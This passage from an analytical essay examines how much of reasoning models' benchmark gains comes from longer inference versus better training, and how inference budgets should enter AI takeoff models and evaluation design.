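| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The extra tokens explain much of the difference between the two splits. On MATH Level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points over a roughly 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method credits those points to training, which would raise training's share in Ord's split from 18% to between 34% and 44%. The rest of the difference may come from the units, since Ho and Berg split a multiple of training compute and Ord split percentage points.

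### How far the split depends on its assumptions

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model. Ord argues that if it wasn't, his conclusion would be stronger, because any other improvements to the base would account for part of the gap at equal tokens and leave even less of it to reinforcement learning. That is true of the gap, but a better base model could also have made long answers more productive, in which case some of the 28 points would be due to those improvements too.

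The straight line is also doubtful near the ends of the scale. A real curve flattens near zero, so a line extended to the left can run too low and make the gap at equal tokens look too small. Ord tried S-shaped curves and still found that longer thinking contributed much more. The result also holds in log-odds. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 10% on the mock AIME, the scores would rise from 10% to 14% and then to 59%. The second step would be 92% of the total gain in percentage points and 85% in log-odds.

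Sampling error matters more on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain by about 3 points, which affects the gap at equal tokens but not the 15-point gain from longer thinking. Longer thinking could therefore account for 56% to 71% of the total gain, before counting errors in the other scores.

These results all come from one pair of models on three tests where long reasoning helps. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks where they could compare pairs of models. Reasoning models also showed little advantage on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a test of creative writing, so on such tasks there is almost no gain to divide between longer thinking and better models.

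The choice with the largest effect is the order of the steps. Ord changed the model first and then lengthened its answers. The analyst could equally give the old model more tokens first and then change the model:

S_new(I₂) − S_old(I₁) = [S_old(I₂) − S_old(I₁)] + [S_new(I₂) − S_old(I₂)]

Separating the two gains requires the old model's score curve, which Ord did not have. A rough substitute is GPT-4o's gain from majority voting, about 3 points on GPQA Diamond per tenfold increase in compute. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained at that rate, a tenfold larger budget would have added 3 of the 24 points, and the better model would account for the other 21. The share from longer thinking would then fall from 63% to 13%, with the same start and end points.

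Both orders are valid. On these figures, the new model alone adds 9 points, extra tokens alone add 3, and combining them adds a further 12. Those 12 points are an interaction, like the term q in the joint fit, and each order assigns all of them to whichever step comes second. Reporting the three parts separately avoids having to choose an order. When a larger budget doesn't change the old model's score, the whole gain in the second step of Ord's split requires both the new model's training and the extra tokens.

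Ord is still right that a user who wants the higher score has to pay for long answers on every question, whatever made those answers productive. On MATH Level 5, they used about 30 times as many tokens, while Ord estimates that the early reasoning training added only around 1% to the cost of training.

### Reinforcement learning and inference on the o1 chart

The comparison of Claude models covers the first move from a chat model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord then asked how much further reinforcement learning would improve scores, using the other panel of OpenAI's o1 chart. In that panel, the score rises from about 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, roughly half the slope of the inference panel. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute, compared with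 100 times more inference compute.

A training curve from OpenAI's o3 launch supports the slope. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord also compared whole models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but it is weak support because OpenAI has not said how much GPT-5 had.

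OpenAI also did not publish how long the answers were at each point on the training panel. If answers grew longer during training, the panel shows the total effect of training, which would be larger than the effect at a fixed number of tokens. The 10,000-fold figure would then be too low for a user with a fixed budget.

Poor returns to reinforcement learning did not matter much at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute.

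Ord extends this to a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He takes that increase to be worth about 1,000 times more inference, and therefore about a million times more reinforcement learning. The million-fold figure depends heavily on the exchange rate between training and inference. If each order of magnitude of pretraining is worth r orders of magnitude of inference, a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth 2r orders of magnitude of inference and 4r of reinforcement learning.

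| Exchange rate r | Inference needed | Reinforcement learning needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1.2 (Jones, on Hex) | 250-fold | 63,000-fold |
| 1.5 (Ord) | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 2.0 | 10,000-fold | 100 million-fold |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb range from 1 to 2, so the estimate spans a factor of 10,000 even if the slopes on the o1 chart are exactly right.

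### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference is often a cheaper way to raise the score than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. But it stresses that the earlier model could not solve some of those tasks at any inference budget, so a ratio such as 10,000 to 100 can apply only where both curves are still rising.

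The reply's main objection to the ratio is thin data. The horizontal axes have no numbers, the slopes are based on a few points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord's additional checks partly address this, but they use data from the same developer, and the slopes in both panels come from the same contest.

Training methods have probably also improved since o1. The reply cites a study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale in which Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of an older method, GRPO, on comparable benchmarks. Such a change would have a large effect because the slope appears in the exponent. If the slope on the o1 training panel doubled to about 30 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000. Nobody has published a curve for a current leading model that would show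 whether this has happened.

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly, so inference that is expensive at launch may not stay expensive. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more.

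A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the 5 to 10 times a year that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend. At ten times a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI attributes the decline to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software for running models, and better chips. It also warns that such small models tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

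This argument is compatible with Ord's decomposition because it is about how the price of a score changes after a model first reaches it, while his figures are about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached its score.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

A model may use more tokens because it thinks longer about the same work or because it takes on more work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates the two by comparing the model's cost with a person's:

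f = C_model / (w·t)

where C_model is the cost of the model's run, w is a person's hourly wage and t is the time the person would need. Suppose people earn $100 an hour. A model that does one-hour tasks for $5 and a successor that does four-hour tasks for $20 both have f = 5%. The bill is four times as high, but so is the amount of human work replaced. If the successor needed $80, f would rise to 20%, and only this kind of increase counts as inference scaling for Greenblatt. It can't go on for long, since at f = 100% the model costs as much as the person.

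Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, roughly as a person's does. Past some length, returns diminish, and each further doubling of task length might take, say, eight times the compute. With a more capable model, cost stays proportional for longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they don't test it.

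The distinction makes no difference on a fixed benchmark. A person needs as much time for a MATH problem now as before, so when Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses 30 times the tokens at a similar price per token, f rises about 30-fold. Ord's split can therefore be right about the move to reasoning on fixed tests while Greenblatt's claim is right about the growth of time horizons.

The two disagree on time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running models on METR's tasks by the human time for tasks at a given horizon. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of human work at its cheapest point and $13 at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than twice the human wage that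 Kwa and colleagues assumed.

GPT-5's figures show how quickly costs rise near the top of a curve. The shorter tasks cost about $10 each and the longer ones $240, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplied the cost by nearly ten, close to the factor of eight Greenblatt had suggested for the range where returns are poor.

Another analysis from Redwood Research tests Ord's distinction on METR's data and disputes his conclusion that the hourly costs of leading models are probably rising. The ratio of model cost to human cost at the 50% time horizon has not increased across successive leading models. Among tasks that models complete, longer ones don't have higher ratios than shorter ones. Horizons also keep doubling about every three months when the analysis caps spending per task at a fraction of human cost, even when that fraction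 is as low as 1/32. At METR's assumed wage, the 1/32 cap would be about $4.50 per hour of human work.

The test with capped spending is the most convincing of the three, because it prevents f from growing and the trend barely slows. The comparison among completed tasks is weaker because a model is more likely to complete a long task when it finds a cheap way to do it, so leaving out failures can understate the cost of difficult long tasks. The ratio at the horizon depends heavily on where on the curve the analyst reads it, as GPT-5's figures show. At the far end, where extra spending improves results little, the ratio mostly reflects how long the tester let the agent run, which may explain some of the disagreement.

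A constant f in dollars also doesn't mean constant computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If developers pass this gain on through lower prices, a model can use about 1.5 times as much computation each year for the same human task while f stays the same. In a fit with the budget in FLOP, this growth would still count as an increase in inference. METR's tasks are also mainly software tasks, and costs could behave differently in other kinds of work.

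### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

More systematic evidence on costs comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens that models used on Epoch AI's benchmark runs by historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁·ln(S/(1 − S)) + β₂·t

The coefficient β₂ is the change in price per year at an unchanged score. The regression includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on the mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7, but with 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it includes a factor of 1, which would mean no decline.

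Part of the fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which any company can run, so sellers have little room for a markup. After dividing by the gain in hardware, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress in inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 model of AI takeoff, notes that this rate is close to the corresponding one for pretraining. But the estimate depends on the sample. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, even those that were worse value than earlier ones, the adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, meaning no progress.

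Reaching a fixed score got cheaper, but running the model with the record score on these tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Both can happen at once. For example, if inference gets ten times cheaper but the next record score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times more.

Gundlach and colleagues also reversed the regression to estimate how fast scores rise at a fixed price per run. This resembles separating longer thinking from better models, but uses dollars instead of tokens. The table gives the rise in log-odds per year. The best-value rows use the models described above, and the record rows use only models that had the highest score at the time.

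| Test and sample | Models or price points | Trend without price control | Trend at fixed price | Share linked to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond, record | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mock AIME, best value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |
| Mock AIME, record | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | negative |
| SWE-bench Verified, best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
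| SWE-bench Verified, record | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 23% |

They conclude that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher prices. The best-value sample supports this, but among record models the estimated share is zero. Each test has only five to seven record models, and their prices rose over time, so the regression can't separate the effect of price from the effect of date. The zero is therefore not good evidence against the estimate of half.

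On the mock AIME, price accounts for 15% of the trend, while longer thinking accounted for 92% of Ord's gain on the same test. The two figures measure different things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are probably similar in size, so using 30 times the tokens cost much more. Across the whole market, however, a buyer could replace a large chat model with a small reasoning model that wrote far more tokens for the same money. A regression on price counts that as progress at a fixed price, though much of it may come from longer thinking. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising inference costs. Token counts for the same models would help distinguish the two explanations.

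Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates a faster fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, it tracks the cheapest model able to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, counting the tokens used as well as their price. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, and two sets of game puzzles.

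In the most striking example, o3 cost $0.30 per GPQA Diamond question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same 81.25% score for $0.0004 per question. This 725-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, far above the report's own average. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year.

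Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a new level may charge a premium until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from lower profit margins rather than less computation. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall, a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves a factor of almost 9 for better methods, smaller models and lower margins together. The report also warns that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that users don't switch every time a cheaper model appears.

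None of these price trends can substitute for the growth of the inference budget in a fit that uses FLOP or tokens, because prices also depend on model size and profit margins.

### What each side has established

Ord has shown that the early gains of one reasoning model on mathematics and science tests were available only to users who paid for much longer answers. He attributes 63% to 92% of the gains to longer thinking. These figures are correct if the effect of changing the model is counted first, but they are not the share of the gains that would have come without better training. The 10,000-to-100 ratio is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's early charts, but it is too uncertain to extrapolate to current models.

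Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence that the cost of a fixed score falls several-fold a year. They have not shown that further reinforcement learning now gives better returns, or that the best available scores will become affordable before developers move on to more expensive ones. Greenblatt's distinction matters for any claim about affordability. The Redwood Research test with capped spending is strong evidence that time horizons on METR's tasks did not grow mainly because models cost more relative to people, but it doesn't show how much computation produced those time horizons. AISI found that newer models mainly solve more tasks, rather than solving the same ones with fewer tokens, which also suggests that better models, not just larger budgets, account for much of the recent progress on its benchmarks.

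A developer could settle much of the remaining dispute by saving copies of a model at several stages of reinforcement learning and running each at the same series of token limits. The differences between the copies' scores at each limit would measure the gain from reinforcement learning, and the rate at which each copy's score rises with the limit would show how much reinforcement learning increases the gain from longer thinking. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could do this easily, while outsiders who compare released models also measure the effects of every other change between them.

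## Using the corrected fit in a takeoff model

At each step, a takeoff model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts that into the share of research tasks AI can do. A larger share speeds up research, which raises effective compute for the next step. The fit supplies this conversion, so it determines when AI can do, say, half of research tasks and how much more it can do after each further gain in compute or algorithms.

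*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents the Full Takeoff Model. In this model, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, once a training run reaches 10³² FLOP of effective compute, and all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only people do the research and about 5 years if AI helps.

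### What changes when the fit includes the budget

Correcting the fit may change the slope of the conversion. Davidson's figures imply a gain of 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a forecaster had measured that slope on models whose inference budgets grew in step with training compute, and 5 of the 20 points came from the growing budgets. At a fixed budget, the gap from 20% to 100% would then be 5.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Crossing it would take almost 11 years instead of 8 at half an order of magnitude a year, Davidson's rough average for human investment alone.

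Davidson's own slope rests on rough evidence, such as the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and how ability varies with brain size. It doesn't need this correction because it doesn't come from a regression. Davidson considers any gap from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible, so the correction is small compared with the uncertainty.

In a simulation with fixed hardware, the main problem is an inflated date coefficient d, such as the earlier example's 7.5 points a year when the true value was 5. A simulation that used 7.5 would implicitly assume that inference budgets keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, but it wouldn't account for the extra compute. After two years, each task would need ten times as much compute, so the chips could run only a tenth as many AI workers as the simulation assumed.

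To avoid this, the model can calculate the budget from the number of workers. If a developer has inference compute K per day and runs N workers that each do one task a day, the budget per task is K/N. Without an interaction term, the fit becomes

S = a + b·log10(C) + g·log10(K/N) + d·t

Running ten times as many workers therefore costs g points of capability.

Suppose a fixed stock of inference compute can run 1 million AI workers at a given budget per worker. At ten times that budget, it can run 100,000. If a research task needs the larger budget, the compute can run at most 100,000 workers when the first AI able to do the task arrives. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the same loss could instead appear as 1 million workers that each take ten times as long.

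The developer can then run more of the more capable workers as the compute needed per task falls. If it falls threefold per year, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues estimated after removing hardware gains, the same chips would run 1 million of these workers after about 2.1 years. If the developer also doubled its inference compute every year, it would reach 1 million in 1.3 years. Price cuts that come from lower profit margins don't help a developer that runs its own chips.

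### How much the number of workers matters

Fewer workers slow research less than proportionally, because the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. A simple version of Davidson's model makes it possible to calculate the effect. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, research output relative to a world without AI is

Y = [Σ s_k·(n_k/(s_k·L))^(−0.5)]^(−2)

Here s_k is the share of tasks in group k, n_k is the number of workers, human or AI, on those tasks, and L is the number of human researchers.

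In this scenario, 10,000 researchers move to whatever tasks AI can't do, and each AI worker is equal to one person. AI can do half the tasks at the small budget and another 10% at ten times that budget. The total stock of compute is the same as in the example.

| Use of the compute | Share of tasks AI does | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget only, 1 million workers | 50% | 6.6 times |
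| Large budget for every task, 100,000 workers | 60% | 6.3 times |
| Half for the easier tasks at the small budget, half for the extra 10% at the large budget | 60% | 9.9 times |
| If the small budget were enough for all 60% | 60% | 11.2 times |

The developer gains a lot from a capability that needs a large inference budget if it uses that budget only on the tasks that require it. In the third row, 50,000 workers running with the large budget do the extra 10%. Output is still lower than it would be if the same capability didn't need the large budget, in which case it would be multiplied by 11.2. Whether heavy inference slows takeoff therefore depends on the comparison, because research goes faster than it would without the capability but slower than it would if a larger training run had removed the need for heavy inference.

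These figures leave out the compute needed for experiments, which Davidson includes as a separate bottleneck on software research. That compute may come from the same chips, so workers that need a lot of compute to run could leave less for the experiments they are meant to run. The formula also has no penalty for dividing work among many researchers at once. With such a penalty, losing parallel workers would matter less, but having slow workers would be worse than having few. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, the parallelisation penalty is the third most important parameter for takeoff speed.

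### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson distinguishes between tasks that AI can perform and tasks that it can automate. AI can perform a task once it can replace one worker, even if it is expensive to run. Automating the task also requires enough runtime compute (Davidson's term for inference compute) to replace everyone who does it. In Davidson's simulations, runtime compute is rarely the constraint.

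The reason is the very large training requirement. Davidson assumes that AGI, an AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. Chips that could finish the training run in 10⁷ seconds, about four months, could afterwards run

10³⁶ / (10⁷ × 10¹⁶) = 10¹³

copies, which matches Davidson's estimate of about 10 trillion. Only tens of thousands of people work on software for leading AI systems, so a developer could give up most of those copies and still have far more AI researchers than human ones.

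In the model, developers can use inference compute to make up for a smaller training run. In one of Davidson's illustrations, an AI trained with a tenth of the required compute compensates with 100 times the thinking time. In another, a training run 100 times too small cuts the output of the available inference compute by a factor of 100. The exchange rate, in orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

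The parameter to adjust in Davidson's takeoff model is the cap on the tradeoff between training and runtime compute, which limits how far extra runtime compute can reduce the training requirement. Davidson ranks it seventh among the most important parameters for takeoff speed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own parameter values.

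The cap matters much more if AGI needs less training. If training takes 10²⁸ FLOP and each copy needs the same compute to run, the calculation above gives 100,000 copies instead of 10 trillion. If the first capable system also needed 100 times the usual inference compute, the chips would run only 1,000 copies. Davidson acknowledges that below about 10²⁸ FLOP there may not be enough copies to speed up research much. Someone who expects AGI from a training run not far above today's should therefore give more weight to inference compute than Davidson does in the central scenario.

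### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of AI automation and economic growth. It represents the trade between training and inference with two equations. The first determines which tasks are possible:

capability = C_T · ι^(1/m)

C_T is the size of the largest training run in effective FLOP, ι is the inference multiplier, and m is the exchange rate. By default, m is 2 and the maximum ι is 10⁵, so inference can extend a training run by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 316-fold. Users can set m between 1 and 4 and the maximum ι between 10³ and 10⁷, which puts the maximum extension between just under sixfold and 10 million-fold.

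The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of this capability, between a starting point and full automation. Because the maximum multiplier is constant over time, inference moves the whole line to earlier dates without changing its slope. A user who believes newer models gain more from large budgets, as AISI found, would have to let the maximum multiplier rise over time.

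The second equation gives the runtime compute that one AI worker needs for task i:

R_i = max(1, C_i/C_T)^m · R_min,i

C_i is the training compute at which task i needs no extra inference, and R_min,i is the minimum compute needed to run a worker on that task. If C_i is ten times the compute of the largest training run so far, each worker needs 100 times R_min,i. *GATE* applies this penalty to each task separately, so simple tasks still take little compute to run.

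The minimum runtime compute per worker also rises steeply with difficulty, from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The default stock of runtime compute at the start of 2025 is 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year. Even if all of it went to the hardest task, it would support only 10,000 workers without a penalty and 100 with a hundredfold penalty. If the largest training run then grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the penalty would fall tenfold each year. With no growth in runtime compute, the number of workers would rise from 100 to 1,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. After that, larger training runs would not further reduce the compute needed for this task.

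An Epoch AI essay on increasing returns derives a simpler rule, in which output is proportional to I·T^c, where I is total inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the exchange rate, which the essay puts at around 1. For tasks that still carry the penalty, the second *GATE* equation has the same form, with m in place of c. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute makes output four times as large, because there is twice as much inference compute and each worker needs half as much of it. With m at the *GATE* default of 2, output would be eight times as large.

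Raising the exchange rate m to model a slower takeoff therefore delays the first workers but makes their number grow faster afterwards. With a higher m, heavy inference makes fewer tasks possible before the training run they would otherwise need, and the workers on those tasks initially take a lot of inference compute to run. Each increase in training compute then reduces that amount by more.

### Entering measured values

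*GATE* counts runtime in FLOP, not tokens, so an analyst using a joint fit should set m to the exchange rate in FLOP. The rough leaderboard estimate of 1.16 in tokens became 0.66 in FLOP, which is below the lowest value *GATE* allows. With m at 0.66 and the default maximum of a 10⁵-fold increase in inference, inference would replace 7.6 orders of magnitude of training, which is hard to believe, so the maximum has to change along with m. If measured score curves level off after two orders of magnitude of extra inference, the maximum should be about 100, and inference would then replace three orders of magnitude of training.

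A score curve for one model covers only part of *GATE*'s inference multiplier. *GATE* measures the multiplier from a model trained on far more data than usual to minimize the compute needed to run it. Part of the default factor of 10⁵ comes from giving up this extra training, and the rest from letting a model reason for longer. An analyst who sets the maximum multiplier from score curves alone will understate how far inference compute can replace training compute, unless the other parameters also describe models with ordinary training.

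Analysts can also easily count inference twice. If they set the compute needed for full automation from scores at maximum effort, those scores already include the benefit of heavy inference, and the multiplier adds it again. The same can happen with algorithmic progress. By default, software efficiency in *GATE* initially grows at 70% a year, a rate based on studies from before reasoning models. If a user replaces it with a faster rate from a regression that includes reasoning models but omits inference budgets, part of the growth in budgets is counted as software progress that requires no extra compute. The safest procedure is to fit the conversion at a low, fixed budget, use a rate of progress measured at the same budget, and use the multiplier to account for inference above that budget.

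Both models use a single exchange rate for all tasks, but the measured slopes differ greatly between benchmarks. If extra inference helps with mathematics and coding but hardly at all with choosing research directions, an average rate will make the models predict that AI can do the hardest tasks sooner than it actually can. Those tasks also hold back research once AI has automated everything else. *GATE* can accept any function for the share of tasks, but the inference multiplier would need a separate value for each group of tasks.

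Takeoff models that measure capability by time horizon also need an assumption about how much inference compute each AI worker uses. Because METR's horizons are plateau scores, extrapolating from them gives the date when a worker with a given horizon first exists, but not how many such workers the available chips could run.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

So far, the extra inference has gone into doing the tasks themselves, which Ord calls inference at deployment. Developers can also use inference during training, by giving a model a large budget, collecting its best results and training another model on them. They run that inference once, while inference at deployment uses compute on every task.

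Ord argues that scaling inference at deployment could slow takeoff. If a developer reaches a new capability by using 100 times as much inference, it can deploy the system on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable system that came from more pretraining. The first human-level systems may cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, profits would not immediately pay for more chips and copies, and safety researchers and policymakers could study the systems before they became widespread.

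The delay may be short in AI research, because a developer can use expensive AI workers on a few valuable problems before they are worth using elsewhere. A developer with many users also has a strong reason to shift compute from inference to training. Forethought gives the example of a model with 10¹² parameters, trained on 10¹³ tokens, that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. By its simplified formula, deployment uses more compute than pretraining after 10 billion answers, or 30 billion with the usual factors of 6 and 2. Once deployment dominates, using ten times as much inference per answer raises total compute almost tenfold, while using ten times as much pretraining raises it only about threefold, because the parameter count grows about threefold.

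Using inference to generate training data could remove the limit on workers much faster than the gradual fall in costs. In the invented example, suppose the 100,000 capable workers each do ten tasks a day, using 100,000 tokens per task. In 100 days they complete 100 million tasks. The developer then trains the same model on these tasks to give equally good answers with 10,000 tokens each. The training set has 10¹² tokens, and training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so the run takes 30 days on the same chips. If the training works perfectly, the chips can then run 1 million capable workers. Even if the first 130 days produced nothing else of value, total output would overtake what the original 100,000 workers would have produced after about 144 days.

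The developer can also repeat the cycle by giving the new model a large budget and training a third model on its results. The best evidence that such a cycle can work comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Two copies of its network played each other using a search through possible moves, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. By Ord's calculation, the program went through about 1,160 rounds of this process in 40 days. With search, the final program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

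Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had therefore made the network quite skilled even with almost no inference, but its rating was still more than 2,000 points lower than with search. By analogy, the 1 million low-inference workers in the example might be clearly better than the old low-inference workers and still much worse than the 100,000 high-inference ones.

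Go also has a perfect check, since every game ends with a known winner. Mathematics and programming come close, and Ord expects the method to work best there. For essays or research plans, the developer would have to use less reliable judgements of quality. The cycle might also level off early, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. Reports suggested that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3, but Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer had yet been seen to use the full repeated cycle successfully for language models.

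Takeoff models represent this second use of inference only indirectly. *GATE* counts the production of artificial training data as part of training, so compute spent on it has the same return as any other training compute. Davidson's model has no term for data, and the closest substitute is to raise the returns to software research. In either model, a user who expects inference during training to work well should also let the compute needed to run existing capabilities fall faster, because the same chips could then run many AI workers instead of a few.

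## Fixing or reporting the inference budget in new evaluations

Analysts have to reconstruct inference budgets because testers have each set their own and reported them incompletely. In new evaluations, testers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same budget, telling each model its budget in advance, running each model at its best setting and stating the cost, or publishing a curve of every model's scores over the same range of budgets.

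### From cost control to score curves

Researchers were asking testers to control for cost before reasoning models appeared. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-tested three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The agents ran their code on example tests and tried to repair it if it failed. As a baseline, the researchers called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the temperature a little each time, and stopped once its code passed the example tests. This baseline was about as accurate as the best agent. Two agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

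"AI Agents That Matter" concluded that accuracy alone can't identify progress, because retrying raises it without any new idea. It recommended plotting accuracy against cost and comparing each agent with the best accuracy available at its cost, including from mixtures of agents. If one agent scores 60% at $1 per task and another scores 80% at $5, a user who sends half the tasks to each gets 70% at an average of $3. An agent that scores 65% at $3 is therefore poor value, even though neither of the other agents is both cheaper and more accurate.

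Kapoor and colleagues also argued that the right unit depends on the reader. Buyers need costs in dollars, but researchers comparing models should avoid dollar figures, partly because some developers get computing more cheaply than others. Technical substitutes for cost can mislead buyers. Mistral used active parameters as a substitute, which made its Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap to run as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B.

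The 2026 proposals go further and include whole curves of performance against compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores over a range of budgets, document the test's rules and justify them by its purpose, and compare model generations at the same budgets across a wide range. Brown also proposes such curves. He wants developers to account for realistic heavy use of inference in their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide what safeguards a model needs. Hariri and colleagues ask testers to specify the whole system that produced the answer, including how it breaks ties and what it submits if no attempt gives a valid answer.

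### One budget for every model

A fixed budget gives the simplest comparison, and a fit to the results needs no budget term. If the budget is small, the evaluation also costs little to run. With a budget of 100,000 tokens per run, a test of 100 tasks with five runs each uses at most 50 million tokens.

A fixed budget goes out of date. Early tests on FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens, the typical test now allows 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. After each increase, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the tester also runs some older models at the new budget. It is cheaper to test at least one generation of new models at both budgets, since the old budget is smaller.

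A developer who knows the limit can train a model to finish just inside it, which raises the score at that budget but perhaps not at others. The developer can also move work to places the limit doesn't cover. A token limit on the model doesn't count a program that the model leaves running for an hour, or a second model that ranks its answers. Hariri and colleagues recommend counting evaluation calls, such as those to a ranking model, separately because some selection methods compare every candidate answer with every other, which takes 45 comparisons for 10 candidates and 4,950 for 100.

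Fixing the number of attempts also affects old and new models differently. When McFadyen and colleagues split one long run into ten short ones, newer models tended to gain less on all five benchmarks, with rank correlations between release date and gain of −0.33 to −0.73. With only six models, each correlation is weak evidence, but all five are negative. A leaderboard that credited the best of ten short attempts would probably favour older models and understate progress.

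### A budget the model knows

Telling the model its inference budget makes planning part of the test. This matches how a user with a fixed budget could run the model. Agents can use large budgets better when they are told how much remains, so a test that omits this information may understate the performance such a user would get.

The tester then needs separate runs for each budget, but this adds little to total token use if the budgets are far apart. Runs at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens use at most 11% more tokens than the 10-million-token runs alone.

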